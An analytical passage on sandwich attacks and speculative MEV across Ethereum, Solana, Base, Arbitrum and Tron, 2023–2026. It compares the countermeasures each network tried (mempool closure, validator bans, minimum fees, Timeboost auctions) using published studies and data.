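In Mancino and Rezzoli's data, one account made about 65% of the private front-runs. The block explorer Etherscan links it to jaredfromsubway.eth, a well-known sandwich bot. If the victims' trades really were private, a leading attacker had followed its targets out of the public mempool, as Yudkowsky's claim would predict. If they were public trades that the archive had missed, the bot was still attacking public trades as before. The newer study's stricter labeling makes its classification more reliable, but it doesn't establish which explanation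 is right for this bot.

Even the higher count implies that private submission prevented most attacks. By Mancino and Rezzoli's figures, sandwich bots hit about one public swap in 30 during those two months, but only one private swap in 2,800. This comparison overstates the protection from private services, since many private swaps come from professional bots that are hard to exploit. But only a very large bias could explain a gap of almost a hundredfold.

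### Fewer attacks in the public mempool

Over the three years they studied, Heimbach and colleagues counted 1,786,785 sandwich attacks by 195 bots in the public mempool, 58 times as many as the private specialists carried out. The daily count was still high in late 2024, when Mancino and Rezzoli found about 1,930 public attacks a day. It then dropped sharply and kept falling through June 2026, when the data end.

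The most likely reason is that many potential victims stopped submitting their swaps publicly. If the public share of swaps fell from 60% to under 20% while total trading stayed the same, attackers lost at least two-thirds of their potential victims. Nobody has separated this effect from other changes in the market, such as shifts in which tokens people trade. The remaining public attacks did not become more evasive. From late 2024 most of them were tight, and many of the earlier wide ones were only pairs of sandwiches that a bot had combined to save on fees.

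Dollar figures for the public attacks should be treated with more caution than the counts. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* (2026) examines several cases in which EigenPhi, a widely used data service, reported huge profits that nobody had made. On March 9, 2026, a bot sandwiched someone who was spending about $4 on a token that had hardly traded. EigenPhi showed a profit of $545,000, but the bot had gained about 19 cents in ETH, plus many tokens that have changed hands only once since.

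## Solana's successive measures against sandwich attacks, 2023–2026

Traders on Ethereum hide their orders by leaving the public mempool. Solana, a faster and cheaper blockchain launched in 2020, never had a public mempool, yet sandwich attacks became far more common there. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach and colleagues count 28.0 million attacks on Solana between July 2023 and June 2026, compared with 1.8 million in Ethereum's public mempool. The 8,631 bots responsible made about $345 million after fees. Solana's main organizations repeatedly tried to stop the attacks, and the ledger shows what happened after each attempt.

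### How Jito exposed pending trades

Solana produces a new block about every 0.4 seconds. The network decides in advance which validator, called the leader, will produce each block, and each leader serves for four consecutive blocks, or slots, at a time. Because everyone knows who comes next, a wallet sends a trade directly to a few upcoming leaders instead of broadcasting it, so those validators can read the trade but ordinary searchers can't.

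In August 2022, Jito Labs released a version of Solana's validator software that opened this traffic to searchers. If a validator chose to run it, a server called a relayer received the transactions addressed to that validator and held each for up to 200 milliseconds. Searchers who subscribed to the relayer's stream could read a trade during the delay and respond with a bundle of up to five transactions and a tip for the validator. A bundle could hold a complete sandwich, as Flashbots' bundles could on Ethereum. According to the *Solana MEV Report* by Helius, a Solana infrastructure company, Jito aimed to share MEV revenue more widely and to stop bots from flooding leaders with failed attempts.

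Few validators ran Jito's software in its first nine months, and the earliest sandwich in Heimbach and colleagues' data dates from August 16, 2023. Trading in memecoins, tokens that people buy mainly to speculate, then grew rapidly. Many memecoin traders use Telegram bots and set loose slippage limits because they would rather overpay than miss a trade. By January 2024, validators with half of the network's stake were running Jito's software. Attacks passed 100,000 a day in February and peaked at about 125,000.

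### Closing the mempool, March 2024

Jito Labs shut off the stream in March 2024, citing "negative externalities impacting users on Solana." In Blockworks' *Jito Labs ends mempool functionality citing impact on Solana users*, the analyst Ren Yu Kong predicted that Telegram traders would suffer far fewer sandwich attacks and that searchers would go back to spamming the network. Helius also describes the risk that somebody would build a private copy of the mempool for a few favored searchers.

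All of this happened to some extent. Attacks fell abruptly and averaged 28,000 a day over the next three months, less than a quarter of the peak. The share of Solana's non-vote transactions that failed reached 75.7% in April, then dropped after developers improved the software that schedules transactions. Memecoin trading was also surging that spring, so the closure may not have caused all of the spam.

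Private mempools appeared too. Several validator operators reported lucrative offers to join one, with documents setting out profit shares and expected earnings. Jito Labs investigated and found that about 10% of the validators in its affiliated stake pool, JitoSOL, were taking part, according to *JIP-4*, a proposal to ban those validators. (A stake pool delegates many owners' coins to validators, which produce more blocks and earn more with more stake.) The closure had removed most of the attacks, but anyone who had a deal with a validator could still carry out the same attack.

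### The Solana Foundation's removals, June 2024

The Solana Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network, delegates some of its own SOL, the network's currency, to validators. In June 2024 it dropped 32 operators from this delegation program for taking part in private mempools. They held 1.5 million SOL, or about 0.5% of the program's stake, according to cryptonewz (2024). They lost what amounted to a grant but could still run validators.

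The Foundation did not explain how it had identified them. Blockworks' *Solana ecosystem reckons with sandwich attacks* describes one method, which is to send small trades with very loose slippage limits and see who attacks them. Jon Wong, an engineer at the Foundation, thought even an "80% type effort" might deter all but the most dedicated attackers.

A developer soon reported that revenue from harmful MEV had not changed, because the remaining private mempools had taken over the business of those that lost their delegation. Almost a month later, a public dashboard still showed an attack every couple of seconds. Jito Labs chief executive Lucas Bruder called the search for attackers a "cat and mouse game" in Blockworks' *Solana users are still getting frontrun*. JitoSOL imposed its own one-time ban in September.

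Even so, attacks averaged 46,000 a day from June 2024 to February 2025. The removals are unlikely to have caused this increase, since trading was close to record levels by December, but they did not prevent it. Helius traces much of the activity to a private mempool run by an operator called DeezNode. In the 30 days to January 5, 2025, DeezNode's bot made 1.55 million sandwich transactions for a profit of $13.4 million. Jito Labs attributed nearly half of all sandwich attacks on Solana to this program.

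Because the attacks persisted, one researcher suggested reversing the original measure. In Blockworks' *Solana should reintroduce a public mempool, researcher says*, Ben Coverston argues that the private mempools were concentrating the profits in a few validators, which could reinvest them in stake and gain more control over the network. A public mempool might lead to more attacks, but it would spread the profits among more competitors.

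### Marinade's blocklist, February 2025

In June 2024, Marinade, the second-largest stake pool, began auctioning its stake to the validators that offered the highest returns. Validators with income from sandwich attacks could afford to bid more. Around the end of 2024, the winning bid corresponded to an annual return of 13.73%, while validators that charged no commission typically paid about 9.4%. About a fifth of the stake in one of DeezNode's main validators came from Marinade.

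In February 2025, Marinade's token holders voted on whether to exclude 73 validators from the auction, as SolanaFloor's *Marinade DAO Proposes Blocklisting 73 Validators to Combat Sandwich Attacks on Solana* (2025) reported. One supporter, the validator Staking Facilities, expected the ban to send "a clear signal" and let people stake with confidence.

By June, Marinade (2025) admitted that attackers had created new validators faster than it could identify and block them. An earlier forum proposal, *Introduction of a New Penalty Mechanism for Sandwich Attackers*, described the same problem. Yudkowsky calls this kind of workaround the nearest unblocked strategy, and it is hard to imagine one nearer than the same operator running the same attack under a new name. Neither source lists the replacement validators, so we can't check how many of the 73 operators came back.

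Marinade then began taking money from the deposits of banned validators to cover the cost of moving its stake elsewhere. It also planned to limit how much stake a new validator could receive, which would make changing identity more expensive. Under its later *Blacklist policy*, detection is automatic and without warning, and the penalty applies once.

Attackers also began to disguise their trades. In August 2025, a group of validators investigated a "private mempool without sandwiches" that promoters were offering to other validators. The group's forum post, *PRIVATE pools without sandwiches?*, shows that a program connected to the pool was splitting sandwich attacks into several steps. In one example, it bought a token twice, moved the tokens to another wallet, waited for the victim's purchase, and then sold everything. The main public trackers, including sandwiched.me, could not reliably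 detect this. The pool grew from 17 validators to 33 within days, and Marinade had delegated stake to 24 of them. It later shrank to 18, but the group did not establish why.

### JitoSOL's delistings, October 2025

Jito's earlier bans had each taken weeks to approve. *JIP-22* replaced them with a standing rule, under which a validator loses its JitoSOL stake if its sandwich rate over ten epochs (about 20 days) exceeds

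max(25%, 2 × the median for all validators).

One commenter questioned the 25% limit, because validators that don't deliberately take part in sandwich attacks rarely stay above 10%, or even 3%, for long. An operator could therefore allow many attacks and stay below the limit, though there is no documented case of anyone trying to do this.

The first wave of bans covered 28 validators in two batches. For the second batch, Jito used data that covered more kinds of sandwich attack. In October 2025, the researchers 0xGhostLogs reported suspicious trades by 23 validators, including six supported by the Solana Foundation, and Jito banned another 15 validators in response. CryptoRank's *Jito bans 15 additional validators after data emerges of widespread sandwich attacks* reports that 93% of attacks by then were wide, meaning the purchase and the sale were in different blocks. Earlier attacks had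 mostly stayed within a single leader's blocks, where they were easy to detect.

### The five periods compared

Heimbach and colleagues divide their data at the dates of these four measures. They call a validator over-represented if its blocks contain more than 1.5 times as many attacks as its share of blocks would predict.

| Period | Attacks per day | Tight | Across several blocks | In slots of over-represented validators |
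|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jito's mempool, Jul 2023–Mar 2024 | 9,000 | 54% | 39% | 50% |
| After its closure, Mar–Jun 2024 | 28,000 | 87% | 13% | 7% |
| After the Foundation's removals, Jun 2024–Feb 2025 | 46,000 | 84% | 15% | 16% |
| After Marinade's blocklist, Feb–Oct 2025 | 26,000 | 18% | 79% | 9% |
| After JitoSOL's delistings, Oct 2025–Jun 2026 | 20,000 | 1% | 96% | 2% |

Measured against the peak of 125,000, closing the mempool was the most effective of the four measures. It looks like a failure in the first row because the average there includes several months with hardly any attacks.

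A validator that learns of a trade through its private mempool doesn't need to attack it in its own block, which would explain the low figures in the last column. It can send a sandwich bundle to the next leader and pay the usual tip, and the leader may not realize what the bundle contains. DeezNode probably worked this way. Its bot made nearly half of all attacks by Jito's estimate, while only 16% of attacks in that period were in over-represented validators' slots. Helius also documents a sandwich that the bot submitted as a Jito bundle. Removing stake from such a validator reduces its income but does little to stop it from attacking trades in other validators' blocks.

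The change in early 2025 fits Yudkowsky's claim best. Tight sandwiches fell from about 39,000 a day to 5,000, while wide ones, which span several blocks, rose from about 7,000 to 21,000. Wide sandwiches are a very close substitute for tight ones, but riskier. Over the three years, another trade in the same pool interfered with 44.6% of attacks on Solana, and 12% of attacks lost money.

The timing does not prove that Marinade's blocklist caused the change. Jito introduced a new protection against front-running in April 2025, and traders were also using older protections more. It's also unclear whether the same people were behind both kinds of attack. The number of bots rose from 2,082 to 4,256 between the two periods, but the study counts Solana wallets and does not trace their owners.

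Counts of wide attacks are also less certain. A program that buys a new memecoin and sells it a few seconds later can produce the same pattern without seeing anyone's order. Requiring sandwiches to make up half of a bot's swaps, instead of a quarter, would reduce Heimbach and colleagues' total for Solana from 28.0 million to 18.0 million. Some of the 20,000 daily attacks in the last period may therefore be ordinary fast trading.

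### From validators to trading apps

As the attacks spread more evenly across validators, victims became concentrated among users of a few trading apps. These apps are websites and Telegram bots that build and submit transactions for the user. Heimbach and colleagues divide each app's share of victims by its share of all swaps, so an app with 2% of swaps and 40% of victims would score 20.

Axiom, a trading website popular with memecoin traders, accounted for 41.4% of victims in the second quarter of 2025 and stayed above 37% afterwards. Its ratio ranged from 13.6 to 20.9. The ratios for three similar apps, Photon, GMGN and BullX, peaked between 13.9 and 20.3. One explanation is that somebody was leaking trades from these apps or the services that carry their transactions. Another is that their users trade obscure tokens in small pools, where sandwich attacks are profitable.

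Part of the concentration comes from how the study counts victims. More than a third of the attacks on Solana enclose several trades, and each trade counts as a victim even though the attacker may have targeted only one. When Heimbach and colleagues restricted the comparison to attacks with a single victim, Axiom's median ratio fell from 18.9 to 8.1, which is still high. The study does not establish that the apps were the source of the leak.

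Many of the victims supposedly had protection. Since April 2025, apps have been able to add a flag called jitodontfront to a transaction. Jito's system then rejects any bundle that places another transaction ahead of the flagged one, which rules out a sandwich contained in a single bundle.

But the flag has no effect outside bundles. An attacker can send the purchase as an ordinary transaction, hope it arrives before the victim's, and send the sale separately afterwards. Axiom had set the flag on 98.5% of its 21.5 million victim transactions. Only 16.5% of the attacks on them included a Jito tip, which suggests most did not use bundles.

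Axiom's share of victims stayed high for more than a year after the flag was introduced, which is stronger evidence that the flag was useless than the 98.5% figure. If Axiom sets the flag on nearly every trade, nearly all of its victims' trades will have it, however many attacks it prevents. Axiom also offers a setting that sends trades only to approved validators, but this can't help if trades leak before they reach any validator.

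### Is sandwiching "way down"?

Max Resnick, the lead economist at Anza, which develops Solana software, gave a more optimistic account in the summer of 2025. In Blockworks' *Solana sandwich attacks ‘way down’*, he credits better software rather than the bans for the decline. In 2024 it was hard to get a transaction into a block, so apps sent each one to many validators, and dishonest validators saw a large share of all trades. Apps later became better at sending a trade only to the validators that needed it, so a group with 10% of the stake would see about 10% of the trades.

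There is good evidence that sandwich attacks declined. Ghost, a tracker of sandwich attacks, found that attackers made less in March and April 2025 than in the same months of 2024, although the network's total revenue was about the same. MEXC, a crypto exchange that republishes industry news, quotes a report that the attacks became about 60–70% less profitable in 2025. That figure deserves less weight because the report partly attributes the drop to the closure of Jito's mempool, which it places in the wrong year.

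Resnick's explanation doesn't account for the attacks that remain. If dishonest validators were seeing only the trades meant for their own blocks, attacks should have become more concentrated in those blocks, but the share of attacks in over-represented validators' slots fell to 2%. Better targeting may well have reduced leaks from validators, but the later attacks probably relied on another source of information or on guesswork.

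Gerzon, Weintraub and colleagues (2025) report the steepest decline in sandwich attacks in *Quantifying the Threat of Sandwiching MEV on Jito*. From February 9 to June 9, 2025, they downloaded lists of recent bundles from Jito's website about every two minutes. They then searched the three-transaction bundles for trades by one account before and after someone else's. They found 521,903 attacks, and the daily count fell from more than 15,000 at the start to about 1,000 at the end. Victims lost at least $7.7 million in total, and the median loss was about $5.

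Gerzon and colleagues call their count a lower bound because it excludes sandwiches with an extra transaction in the bundle and attacks made without a bundle. Heimbach and colleagues' average of 26,000 a day would give about 3.1 million attacks in those four months, six times Gerzon and colleagues' count. The two studies are compatible if bots were switching from bundles to wide attacks, as the era table also suggests.

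Users' own precautions gave the bots a reason to switch away from bundled attacks. One bundle can't contain another, so a trader can keep a trade out of an attacker's bundle by sending it alone in its own bundle. Gerzon and colleagues found 865 million single-transaction bundles with tips too small to buy faster treatment, and infer that the senders wanted protection. These bundles cost about $2.4 million in total, less than a third of a cent each, and became more common as bundled attacks declined. But like Jito's flag, they can't stop an attacker from sending separate transactions before and after the trade.

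The public trackers also have gaps. MEXC cites sandwiched.me's finding that 0.72% of Solana's blocks contained a sandwich. Solana produces more than 200,000 blocks a day, so this would be roughly 1,500 blocks, and each would need to contain more than a dozen attacks to match Heimbach and colleagues' daily averages for 2025. Sandwiched.me detected wide attacks but missed many that used split trades or several wallets. However, these disguised attacks were a small part of the total, and split trades reached only about 6% of attacks by mid-2026, so the disagreement must also come from how strictly each source defines an attack.

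Even on the broadest count, attacks fell by more than half between the 2024–25 period and the last period. Under a narrower definition, they seem to have almost stopped. In the nine months to June 2026, a tracker that counted only tight sandwiches would have found about 200 a day, while one that also counted sandwiches spread across several blocks would have found about 19,000.

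## Hidden queues, arrival-order rules and sold priority on other chains, 2023–2026

Solana's sandwich attackers depended on someone leaking pending trades, because the chain has no public mempool. The major rollups reveal even less, because every transaction goes to a single sequencer whose queue outsiders can't read. Other designs control the order of transactions instead, either by executing them as they arrive or by auctioning a head start.

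### Sandwich attacks without a view of the queue

To sandwich a trade on a rollup, an attacker has to guess that a victim's order is coming and hope that their own two orders land on either side of it. Gogol and colleagues estimate that this would work only 5% to 20% of the time, even if the attacker guessed the right pool.

A search of five rollups (Arbitrum, Base, Optimism, Unichain and ZKsync) from January to September 2025 found 54,527 cases in which one trader bought before somebody else's purchase and sold after it in the same block. Base accounted for 93% of them, but most don't look like attacks. A sandwich attacker sells what it has just bought, so its two trades should be about the same size. On Base, they were within 10% of each other in only 14.3% of cases. The median bot involved on Base also produced only 14 of these patterns in nine months, while sending about 6,300 transactions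 a day.

Gogol and colleagues conclude that about 95% of the patterns are false positives and that the median one lost money after fees. Both figures depend on an approximate profit model, which would put the profit from the sandwich in the first worked example at 200 USDC instead of 796. The mismatched sizes and the bots' other business also suggest that most of the patterns are false positives, and neither depends on that model.

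Heimbach and colleagues got a similar result with a stricter search. In three years of data, they found no persistent sandwich bots on Arbitrum and four on Base. Those four made 1,889 attacks and earned about $3,000 before fees. Only 239 of the attacks fell within the nine months that Gogol and colleagues studied, and those were spread over several blocks. So under the stricter method, essentially none of the 50,952 same-block patterns on Base count as the work of a dedicated sandwich bot.

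The attacks on Base came in three short bursts:

- In August 2023, one bot made 202 attacks over 16 days, during a documented fault that exposed pending transactions. More than half were tight, and the bot's fees closely followed its victims' fees.
- In early 2025, another bot made 239 attacks, mainly on three wallets that spent a similar amount of ETH on a different token about every two minutes. These wallets repeated the routine more than 230 times, so the bot could buy ahead of them without seeing their orders. It succeeded about half the time.
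- In April 2026, two bots that probably had the same operator made 1,448 attacks. Their victims also traded in regular patterns, but the bots matched even unusual fees, so they may have seen some pending transactions.

The 2023 burst suggests that some attackers were ready to sandwich trades on Base whenever they could read the queue, although few would have bothered for so little money.

Heimbach and colleagues also found no attacks on Monad, a fast chain that, like Solana, sends trades only to upcoming block producers. But Monad opened only in November 2025, whereas Solana had been running for more than three years before the first attack in their data.

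These results show that sandwich attacks are rare where the queue is hidden, but they can't show where the attackers went. None of the studies covers a period when the rollups had a public mempool, so there are no sandwich bots to follow from a public queue to a hidden one.

### Transactions that search for their own opportunity

Arbitrage between pools doesn't need a victim's pending order, and it flourished on rollups. On Ethereum, a searcher normally finds a profitable route on its own computer, then sends one transaction to take it. On a rollup, the searcher can't see which trades are about to move prices, but transactions cost very little, so it can send one that searches for a route when it executes. A smart contract reads the current prices in several pools and trades if some route would be profitable. Otherwise it stops, and the searcher loses only the fee.

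Such a transaction is a probe, and the strategy is called speculative MEV, or spam when searchers send probes in bulk. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) compares two probes that called the same function of one contract on Base. One read the prices in several pools and ended without a trade. The other bought a token called TYBG with ETH and sold it for slightly more ETH. Probes can reuse the same instructions, and one bot on Optimism sent an identical message almost eight million times.

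A probe that happens to land just after a large trade acts as a backrun, even though its sender knew nothing about the trade. By the standard of similarity used so far, this is very different from a sandwich, because the searcher has no particular victim and does not worsen anyone's price.

The harm falls on the network instead. Every computer that keeps a full copy of the ledger has to process and store the probes, including those that find nothing. Etherscan and other services that index blockchains announced they would end free access to data on Base, citing the cost of handling so many transactions.

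Some arbitrage bots on rollups work differently. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) separates bots on Base that choose a route in advance from bots that search for one during execution. From June 2025 to February 2026, the probing bots accounted for 23% of arbitrage activity but 95% of failed attempts, and used 20% of the chain's gas.

### How many probes a block attracts

Suppose that users' trades in one block create arbitrage opportunities worth r in total, and that searchers send S probes. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, start from a block in which transactions run in random order. An opportunity goes to the first probe that comes after it. Relative to the S probes, the opportunity is equally likely to appear in any of S + 1 positions: before all of them, between any two, or after the last. Only in the final position does nobody catch it, so the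 probes capture it with probability S / (S + 1). Shared equally among S probes, the expected revenue of each one is

r / (S + 1).

If a probe costs c in fees, searchers keep adding probes as long as this revenue exceeds c. They stop when the two are equal, which gives

S = r / c − 1.

With opportunities worth $1 per block, the result depends on the fee as follows:

| Fee per probe | Probes per block | Share of the opportunities captured | Total fees |
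|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 99 | 99% | $0.99 |
| $0.02 | 49 | 98% | $0.98 |
| $0.10 | 9 | 90% | $0.90 |

In every row, the searchers spend everything they earn. The number of probes varies widely, but the amount of arbitrage hardly changes. Raising the fee tenfold removes 90 of the 99 probes and still leaves 90% of the price gaps closed. The argument for a minimum fee is that most of the probes sent at the lower fee add almost nothing to what a handful would achieve.

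*Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) reaches nearly the same number from different assumptions. In its model, a fixed group of players decides when to act, an opportunity appears at a random moment, and the first player to act after that moment wins. The players learn of the opportunity only after a delay, so they have to act often without knowing whether it has appeared. When each action costs 1% of the prize, the total number of actions is between 99 and 100, approaching 99 as the number of players grows.

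Wang and colleagues' model treats all searchers as equally good, but one with a faster connection or a better contract could win more than its share and keep a profit. The simple formula also assumes that the block has room for everyone. In a full block, probes compete with ordinary users for space and raise the price for both. Enlarging the block lowers the price, which attracts more probes, and they take a growing share of the added space with each increase. Once the price reaches the minimum, any further space stays empty.

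In the model, if the value of arbitrage grows in proportion to users' trading, the probes' share of the gas rises at first and then levels off before they crowd out everyone else.

### Bigger blocks and minimum fees on Base

After Ethereum's Dencun upgrade cut rollups' costs in March 2024, Base repeatedly raised its gas target, the amount of computation it aims to fit into a block. From the upgrade to the peak in June 2025, the gas used by probing contracts grew 184-fold, while all other gas use grew 11.4-fold. Probing started from a low level, which makes its growth look more dramatic, but it still took up about half of the capacity Base had added by early 2025.

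Solmaz and colleagues found that in the first quarter of 2025, contracts used for arbitrage between pools consumed 51% of the gas on Base and 55% on Optimism but paid only 23% and 17% of the fees. Of their transactions that touched an exchange, 6.3% on Base and 12% on Optimism resulted in a trade, compared with 95.8% on Ethereum itself.

Base cut its gas target from 70 million to 50 million on June 18, 2025. Over the next 30 days, gas used by probes fell by 34% and other gas use fell by 24%, so the probes' share of the total dropped only from 37% to 34%. The cut may not account for all of that drop, because another change was introduced during the same 30 days.

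On July 7, Base introduced Flashblocks, which divide each two-second block into 200-millisecond slices. A probe that reads dozens of pools uses a lot of gas and may not fit into an early slice, so a lighter transaction can reach the opportunity first. Wu and Öz found that the bots with the broadest searches lost ground after the change, and that the probing bots that survived tended to search less per attempt. That September, a surge of token launches created new opportunities and brought probing back for a while, mostly by bots that soon disappeared.

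In December 2025, Base set a minimum price for gas and then raised it four times. Wang and colleagues compare the days after each step with an equally long period just before it:

| Date | New minimum (gwei) | Probing gas | Other gas | Probes' share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 5 | 0.0002 | −40% | +9% | 27% → 17% |
| Dec 18 | 0.0005 | −55% | +19% | 23% → 10% |
| Jan 23 | 0.001 | +104% | −6% | 6% → 12% |
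| Feb 3 | 0.002 | +48% | −6% | 10% → 15% |
| Feb 20 | 0.005 | −20% | −3% | 12% → 10% |

At the last minimum, a probe that uses a million gas costs 0.000005 ETH, or one cent when ETH is at $2,000. An ordinary user making a single swap would barely notice the fee, but if probes succeed only once in a hundred attempts, an extra cent per attempt adds a dollar to the cost of each success.

Probing rose after two of the five increases in the minimum. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile prices may have created more arbitrage during those weeks. The minimum rose 25-fold between the first step and the last, but probing fell much less than the simple formula implies, perhaps partly because many bots were already paying more than the minimum. Still, probing fell from a peak of more than half of gas in early 2025 to mostly under 10% from March to June 2026.

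After Base's changes, the remaining probing bots paid higher priority fees, and successful arbitrage made up a larger share of the chain's fee revenue. This displacement is encouraging because some of the business went to bots that close the same price gaps while wasting less block space, after the patch made one method of arbitrage more expensive. Wu and Öz describe this mainly as selection, with unsuited bots dropping out. It is unknown whether their owners came back with better ones.

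There is no sign of a mass migration of bots from Base to Arbitrum, another rollup. Probing took a larger share of gas on Arbitrum than on Base on most days from September 2025 to April 2026, but the amount of gas it used on Arbitrum fell by 23% from the 90 days before January 9, 2026, to the 90 days after.

### Hidden queues or cheap blockspace?

Arbitrum's queue was just as private as Base's, but it had no such flood of probes, so hiding the queue was not enough to cause one. In the first quarter of 2025, arbitrage contracts used only 7% of Arbitrum's gas, and more than half of their transactions that touched an exchange ended in a trade.

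One difference is the gas price. Arbitrum sets its own minimum, which was 0.01 gwei from Dencun until January 2026. From Dencun to May 2025, arbitrage bots paid a median gas price of 0.01 gwei on Arbitrum, 0.0061 on Base and 0.0005 on Optimism. Unlike Base and Optimism, Arbitrum also did not raise its capacity after Dencun.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fees, because Arbitrum also executes transactions in order of arrival and produces a block every quarter of a second, compared with every two seconds on Base and Optimism. On Base, a searcher could offer a low fee to get a place near the end of a block and profit from any price gaps left by earlier trades. An arrival-order rule removes that option, so the searcher has to time each attempt.

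Base provides better evidence because its queue stayed hidden throughout. As blocks grew and minimum fees were introduced, probing rose from a small share of gas to more than half, then fell to under a tenth. Across 912 days of data, a 1% higher gas target was associated with 1.64% more probing gas. Arbitrum provides a weaker test. When it doubled its minimum price in January 2026, probing gas fell by 23%, but other gas also fell by 16%, so probing's share only dropped from 21.5% to 20%. A temporary rebound in February came mostly from three new contracts, two of which had the same operator.

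This suggests that a hidden queue gives searchers a reason to probe, while the price and supply of blockspace determine how much they probe. Wang and colleagues expect encrypted mempools to give searchers the same reason to probe. To measure the effect of hiding the queue alone, we would need a low-fee chain with a public queue for comparison. Tron might work, but none of these studies measures probing there.

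Speculative MEV is therefore a poor example of displaced sandwiching. It may well replace the targeted backruns that searchers would have made if they could read the queue. But it grew when block space became cheap and shrank when it became more expensive, and neither change made sandwich attacks easier or harder.

### First come, first served on Tron

Tron, one of the ten largest blockchains by value held in financial applications, has a public mempool. To prevent front-running, it requires block producers to execute transactions in the order they receive them. An attacker can read a victim's pending transaction but can't pay to go first. According to Tron, this blocks about 98% of front-running transactions, and the bots behind the rest mostly fail.

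Attackers can exploit any arrival-order rule because transactions take time to cross the network. Suppose a victim's order takes 150 milliseconds to reach the block producer but passes an attacker's computer after 40. If the attacker's fast connection to the producer takes 60 milliseconds, the attacker's purchase arrives at 100 milliseconds, ahead of the order that prompted it. The producer then follows the rule correctly and executes the front-run first.

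Heimbach and colleagues found 38,567 sandwich attacks on Tron between August 2024 and June 2026. Twelve bots carried them out, earning $901,000 before fees and $643,000 after. Typically, 13 transactions separated the attacker's purchase from the victim's, and another 23 separated the victim's purchase from the attacker's sale, so the attackers had only rough control over where their transactions landed in the order.

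The attacks were spread almost evenly across block producers, so it is unlikely that a few dishonest producers were responsible. Heimbach and colleagues think the bots probably won races like the one above. Tron's software lets anyone ask a node for its list of pending transactions, so a bot could keep polling many nodes and respond as soon as a suitable order appeared. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't show how the bots learned of the orders.

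About 95% of these attacks made money before fees, which seems to conflict with Tron's claim that the bots mostly fail. However, the study kept only bots that profited on at least 60% of their sandwiches, so the high success rate partly reflects how it chose the bots. The 98% figure is harder to check, because when an attacker loses the race, its purchase lands behind the victim's and leaves no sandwich to count. We would need to know how many such attempts there were.

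The extraction was also very concentrated. Nine of the twelve bots appear to have one operator, since they got their first funds from the same wallet and no two of them ever attacked the same pool. The twelve bots probably belong to four operators in total. Fees took 29% of attackers' gross profit on Tron, where they can't bid for position, compared with 59% for the specialists who attacked private trades on Ethereum.

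Arbitrum used the same arrival-order rule as Tron, but with a hidden queue, and had no persistent sandwich bots. The two chains differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that hiding the queue prevents sandwiching far better than the ordering rule does. On Tron, the rule seems to have preserved the attack in a form that rewards speed instead of fees.

### Selling a head start on Arbitrum

On Arbitrum, ordering transactions by arrival led trading firms to race for CEX-DEX arbitrage. Each firm had a reason to spend money on faster connections and to send duplicate transactions in case one arrived sooner. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed batch auctions as a remedy for such races, but Arbitrum sold the speed advantage instead.

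Its system, Timeboost, began on April 17, 2025. For each one-minute round, traders submit sealed bids over 45 seconds. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, or a reserve price if there is no other bid. With bids of $40 and $25, for example, the winner pays $25. During its minute, the winner can use an express lane whose transactions execute as soon as they arrive, while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds. If a rival's transaction arrives 150 milliseconds before the winner's, the winner's still executes first.

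The winner cannot see other people's pending orders, so the express lane is useful mainly for reacting to public information such as a price on Binance. The stated aims were to reduce the races and the spam they cause, and to collect some of the profit for the Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the chain.

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2026) covers 494,608 of these auctions and 48.5 million express-lane transactions, up to April 13, 2026. Three entities won 99.74% of the rounds. Two are trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, which together won 77%, and the third, Kairos, is a reseller. The lane mostly carried CEX-DEX arbitrage, and three contracts used for it received 89% of the transactions. In an average round, only about 11% of the blocks contained an express-lane transaction.

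The evidence on spam is mixed. Express-lane transactions failed 30.5% of the time, which suggests that a head start did not guarantee a successful trade. But the failure rate for all Arbitrum transactions fell slightly, from 13.8% before Timeboost to 12.6% after. Express-lane transactions were less than 5% of the total, so their high failure rate had little effect on the overall figure. Regular transactions failed about 11.8% of the time after the launch.

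Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost moved spam into the express lane without necessarily reducing it. That seems too harsh, given that the overall rate fell. A before-and-after comparison can't establish that Timeboost caused the fall, but a study by Agostino Capponi and Brian Zhu, cited by Wang and colleagues, used a comparison group and found that Timeboost reduced duplicate submissions.

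The failure rate is also an incomplete measure of spam, because a probe can find nothing and still end normally. Only about 0.005% of transactions from the largest arbitrage bots on Base technically failed, although fewer than 1% made a trade. Bots on Arbitrum more often let an unsuccessful attempt fail, so the failure rate measures spam better there. By Wang and colleagues' broader definition, probing still used about a fifth of Arbitrum's gas in late 2025, months after Timeboost began.

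### The reseller and the fall in auction revenue

To value a minute of priority, a bidder has to predict, before the minute starts, how much prices will move during it. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2026) found that bids were only weakly related to arbitrage profits in individual rounds. The relationship was stronger when averaged over longer periods, so the firms could predict which days would be profitable better than which minutes would be.

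Kairos bids for the whole minute of express-lane access and resells it one transaction at a time, so a searcher can wait until an opportunity appears before paying. Its standard service collects transactions for about 100 milliseconds and forwards them in order of the payment offered. Few searchers used Kairos for most of Timeboost's first year. It paid Arbitrum 301 ETH for express-lane rounds up to April 2026 and received only 12 ETH in payments visible on the blockchain.

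Kairos then introduced special lanes for CEX-DEX arbitrage, which skip some of the checks to save time and bill customers off the blockchain. What followed took two weeks:

- On February 12, 2026, Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding in Arbitrum's auction or cut their bids sharply. Kairos began to win nearly every round at close to the reserve price.
- On February 18, Arbitrum raised the reserve price substantially, and for a time nobody bought the express lane at all.
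- On February 25, Arbitrum lowered it again. Kairos went on to win about 78% of the rounds, with the two firms bidding only occasionally.

The price paid in the auction fell from 62.7% of the highest bid in early February to 14.8% after the change. Messias and Ferreira Torres report that the average price of a round fell from between $10 and $30 to $5.65. Timeboost had brought in 2,443 ETH, or about $7.1 million, by mid-April 2026, most of it while Wintermute and Selini were bidding against each other.

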